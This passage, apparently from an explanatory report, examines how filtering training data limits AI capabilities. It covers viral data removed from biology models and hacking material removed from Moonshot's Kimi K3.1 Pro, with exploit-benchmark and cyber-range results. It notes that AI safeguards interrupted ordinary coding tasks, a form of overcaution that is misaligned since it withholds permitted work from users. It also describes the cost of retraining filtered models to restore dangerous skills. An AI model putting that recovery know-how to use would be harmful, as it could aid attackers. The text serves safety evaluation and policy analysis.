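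Princeton CITP's summary of the study, *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, overstates this result in its heading "The Dangerous Knowledge Was Never Truly Gone". A correlation of 0.16 is weak, and Wei and colleagues say the model's current abilities are limited and "not readily exploitable for malicious purposes". They ran the same test on Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with no special training on genomes, and Evo 2 did 53% better. Llama therefore reached about two thirds of Evo 2's score, so much of the signal may have come from the measurements used to fit the predictor.

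The rest probably came from biology that viruses share with other organisms. Viral proteins are made of the same amino acids as cellular ones and fold by the same physical rules, so a model that has learned what usually breaks a protein can apply this to viral proteins. Maiwald's team found more direct evidence when they trained the filtered model further on measurements from non-viral proteins alone. This closed between a third and nearly two thirds of its original gap on viral mutations, depending on the test. The filtered model gained less than an unfiltered model did from the same training, which suggests that some of the missing information could only come from viral data.

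A developer can remove every virus from the corpus and still leave information relevant to viruses, as with the lighthouse date and the report on its anniversary. Also removing proteins similar to those in viruses, as the broadest filter did, takes out more of this information, but no developer could remove the general rules of protein folding without making the model useless.

### Whether size, data and skill still protect

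Filtering costs more to undo in larger models, which is a point in its favor. By the conversion Maiwald's team used, fully restoring a model's ability to fill in amino acids cost about $1 at 150 million parameters, $14 or $15 at 650 million, and $47 to $79 at 3 billion. The cost rose somewhat faster than the number of parameters. If that continued, recovery might cost roughly $3,000 to $14,000 for a model with 98 billion parameters, the size of the largest ESM3, though this is a rough extrapolation from three sizes of one design. That cost would deter a casual user but not a well-funded group, and EvolutionaryScale has released only a much smaller ESM3 as an open model.

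A user also needs suitable data and the skill to retrain a model, though the skill is becoming less of an obstacle. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black report in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that an AI engineer with no background in biology used a coding agent to fine-tune Evo 2 on human viruses in one weekend for about $760. They judge the actual risk to be low because other public models already do better.

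Data could be a more lasting obstacle where it isn't already public. Righetti and colleagues estimate that training AlphaFold 2, an earlier version of the protein-structure model, cost about $1 million, while the collection of protein structures it learned from cost about $12 billion and took decades to build. Measuring what a virus does also takes much longer than reading its genetic sequence. A model may need those measurements to predict traits that depend on how the virus interacts with a living body.

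*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes controlling new data before AI developers can train on it. The proposal sorts biological data into five levels. The lowest covers the vast majority of data and carries no restrictions, and the highest covers measurements of changes that could make a potential pandemic virus more dangerous. Approved scientists could analyse the most sensitive data inside a secure computing system but could not take a copy away. The restrictions would lapse for a virus causing a serious outbreak, when sharing data quickly can save lives.

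In Maiwald's study, what models learned about one family carried over only slightly to others. This supports the proposal, since controls on one family's data might limit what models learn about it without affecting research on others. But the controls would apply only to new data, so sequences already in public databases would remain available. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models use sequences alone to predict how well a virus will survive and spread. If models can learn enough from sequences, restricting laboratory measurements will protect much less, and the levels would have to change.

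## A leading open model trained with less hacking material

Developers can also filter training data to weaken a skill, such as hacking, instead of keeping out facts about a subject. The clearest public example is Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released on 23 October 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Moonshot's download page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, and Moonshot published the weights for anyone to download on 4 November. Before publishing them, it removed security-related material from part of the model's training and compared the result with a version trained with that material.

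### What Moonshot removed

Moonshot noticed that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as post-training grew. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company traced this to security content in the general mid-training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the general coding tasks. Maier writes that nobody had trained the model to hack on purpose, but that seems generous, since rewarding a model for solving security tasks is a direct way to teach it to hack.

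Moonshot measured the effect with its own test, which uses real flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. It must write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to take control of the program, and retrieve a hidden string to prove it worked. It has three attempts at each task and no tight limit on time or tokens. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores, including one for a rival open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

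| Model | Tasks solved | Tasks failed |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% | 9.5% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% | 19.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 14.3% |

### A sixth of the gain, or twice the failures

Without the removal, K3.1 Pro scored 90.5%, which was 57.2 points higher than K3's 33.3%. The removal lowered the score to 81.0%, a loss of 9.5 points, or about a sixth of the gain. It also doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19.0%.

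The first comparison is more relevant to someone attacking a single program, because the released version still gives them about a four in five chance of success. The second matters more for an attack that needs several exploits to work in a row. If each exploit succeeds independently, a chain of five would work 61% of the time with the unfiltered version (0.905⁵) and 35% of the time with the released one (0.81⁵).

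These figures may rest on very few tasks. All four scores match whole numbers of tasks out of 21 (7, 19, 17 and 18), which suggests that the test has 21 tasks or a small multiple of that. If it has 21, the model solved two fewer tasks with the material removed. Two equally capable models, each with an 86% chance of solving every task, would differ by at least two tasks about half the time. Luck matters less when some tasks are much harder than others, but a difference of two tasks is still weak evidence that the removal had any effect. The improvement from K3's seven tasks to 17 or 19 is much too large to be explained by luck.

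### Why the skill survived

Suppose a booking form crashes whenever a visitor enters a very long name. To fix it, a programmer has to read the code, find the line that mishandles the name, reproduce the crash and check the repair. An attacker starts with much the same work, then tries to turn the crash into control of the program. A model that has practised ordinary debugging has therefore practised much of what hacking requires. According to Antipov (2026), in the Russian security news report *Модель Kimi K3.1 Pro научилась ломать Linux без спроса*, the company Moonshot similarly thinks that getting better at programming, finding bugs and carrying out long series of steps improves a model's hacking even without training in hacking.

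The date the lighthouse opened is different because it appears in only a few documents, and practice at recalling other dates doesn't help a model find it. A larger body of facts, such as medicine, is harder to filter out completely, but Rathi and Radford produced a very large effect by filtering medical text throughout pretraining.

A skilled model can also make up for some missing facts by experimenting. When an exploit fails, the program's behavior gives the model information for its next attempt, much as feedback from a proof checker helps a model find a proof it has never read. In Moonshot's test, the source code and the hint also gave the model many of the facts. The flaws had been disclosed recently, so the model might not have read about them even if its training data had included more hacking material. A test of the model's recall of well-known flaws, without access to any code,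 might have shown a larger loss.

Moonshot AI also removed the material late in training. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as "a post-trained version of Kimi K3", so Moonshot had finished pretraining the base model by July, and any security text in the pretraining data had already shaped the weights. K3 could already solve a third of the tasks. Removing material from later training could limit further improvement, but there was no reason to expect it to erase what the model had already learned.

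Moonshot may also have missed some relevant material, because a bug report can help someone repair a program or attack it. The comparison can't show how much of the remaining 81% comes from general coding, pretraining or material the filter missed. To separate these sources, a developer would have to pretrain another model without security text and give it the same coding practice, which would be very expensive for a model this size.

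### Tests since the weights appeared

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has since tested the released model on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model attacks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, found that K3.1 Pro did about as well on three new ranges as Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June. One range imitates a small company's network with sensible basic protection, including antivirus software on every machine. K3.1 Pro completed the whole attack there in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Neither model completed the hardest range, Zero Energy.

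K3.1 Pro did not refuse any task. Faisal (2026) explains in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* that AISI used it as released, through Moonshot's API, but switched off the safeguards on Mythos 5. He puts the cost of a successful run at about $42.

These results show that the model still has a good deal of hacking ability on tasks outside Moonshot's own test. AISI had no unfiltered version to compare, so the results don't show what the removal achieved. In July, the older K3 had completed one of ten attempts on a less protected range with no active defenders.

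Results on the hardest range, Zero Energy, also suggest that coding skill doesn't fully determine hacking skill. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Moonshot AI reports 65.7% for K3.1 Pro and 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. But GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy in every run it completed, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The coding comparison is imperfect because the scores for rival models come from a mixture of sources. OpenAI's safeguards may also have interfered with some coding tasks, while AISI tested the model with its cyber safeguards off.

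### The arguments over releasing it

Moonshot says it aims not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). The company says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months, and GPT-6 Astra's success on Zero Energy fits that claim. It also argues that open models help defenders inspect their own software, especially old programs that seldom get a security review.

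Critics can accept all this and still object that Moonshot is measuring the wrong frontier, because attackers are limited to the models they can use. The companies behind the strongest closed models can block requests and close accounts, so a weaker open model can still give attackers new capabilities.

How K3.1 Pro compares with other models depends on the test. On Moonshot's 21 exploit tasks, it scored below DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, while the unfiltered version would have scored above it. Each difference would be a single task. On AISI's ranges, K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to reach the level of Mythos 5.

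Moonshot's rule also sets no fixed limit. Each time a closed developer releases a better hacking model, the rule allows a more capable open one a few months later, whether or not defenders have had time to prepare. AISI estimated in July that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, and its December results suggest that the gap has roughly held. The hacking capability that anyone can download therefore keeps rising about as fast as that of closed models.

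Maier calls the with-and-without comparison "rare" and worth having, but points out that 81% is a high score for a model anyone can download. Moonshot can't recall the weights if someone finds a harmful use for them. Antipov adds that nobody yet knows how hard it would be to restore the ability Moonshot tried to weaken, and that the company has offered no independent evidence that its method lasts.

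The model's size gives some protection against retraining. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) recommends running the earlier model, which has the same number of parameters, on at least 64 AI chips. Retraining such a model takes far more equipment than the small filtered models that researchers restored for less than $100, although a determined user could rent it. Moonshot is in the best position to measure how much computation is needed, because it could fine-tune the released model on security tasks until it matched the unfiltered version, which only Moonshot has. But the two versions differ by at most 9.5 points on this test, so attackers would still have most of the ability even if the removal proved very hard to reverse.

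### Whether K3 learned from a filtered teacher

The older K3 had been surprisingly weak at hacking for a model that coded so well. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it in July. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used ExploitBench, a set of 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. K3 scored 32% on the benchmark, which gives credit for partial progress. It never gained full control of the program, while the leading American models did so on 20 of the 41 tasks on average. On a simulated company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading models.

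K3 did gain full control in a third of Moonshot's own tasks. The two tests cover different software and give the model different amounts of help, so a score on one is weak evidence of the likely score on the other.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers an explanation. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, had accused Moonshot of distillation, meaning that it trained K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Claude Fable. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so Claude's outputs would contain plenty of coding but very little hacking. If K3 learned from them, it could have become good at coding without learning the harder parts of exploitation. In that case, the classifiers would have filtered K3's training data while leaving Claude's own abilities intact.

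Moonshot's notes on its coding tests show that such safeguards also interrupt ordinary work. In one long software test, Fable 5 "hit fallbacks" on 35% of tasks, which apparently means a safeguard passed the work to another model. In one of Moonshot's own coding tests, 10% of tasks triggered the cyber safeguard on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anyone collecting these models' outputs would therefore probably get fewer or poorer examples of work that resembles hacking.

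However, the timing makes a large influence from Fable unlikely. Anthropic announced Fable 5 together with Mythos 5, which AISI dates to June, and Moonshot released K3 on 16 July. Moonshot therefore had at most about six weeks to collect Fable's outputs and train on them, though it could have collected material from earlier Claude models for longer.

The security company Irregular also found more hacking knowledge in K3 than the hypothesis would suggest. In Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, K3 solved several short tasks involving browser exploitation and memory corruption, but had no confirmed successes on the hardest open-ended research tasks. Irregular attributes the gap between K3 and the best closed models more to reliability over long operations than to basic security knowledge. A filtered teacher could still be part of the reason, since a classifier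 would block long records of successful attacks. But K3 may also have been several months behind, like other open models.

K3.1 Pro's score on Moonshot's test rose from 33.3% to 81.0% after much more reinforcement learning, even with the security material removed. This doesn't settle the question. If a filtered teacher had left a gap in K3's abilities, general practice seems to have filled much of it within about three months.

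Researchers could test the hypothesis directly with an open-weight teacher, because they would control its safeguards. They would train two copies of the same starting model on the teacher's answers. The first copy would get all the answers. The second would get only those that passed a classifier blocking hacking requests, plus enough extra coding answers that both copies trained on the same amount. If the hypothesis is right, the two copies should code about equally well, and the second should be clearly worse at exploits. Researchers could measure how much the teacher contributed by comparing both with a third copy trained without its answers.

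An easier check would be to test K3 itself. Anthropic's classifiers also block help with chemical and biological weapons. If K3 learned mainly from filtered Claude outputs, it should be unusually weak on the blocked parts of those subjects too, but about as good as expected on closely related material that the classifiers allow. If K3 is only a few months behind, its performance should not change sharply between blocked and allowed material. But Moonshot's own choice of training data could produce a similar pattern, so the experiment with matched copies would give stronger evidence.
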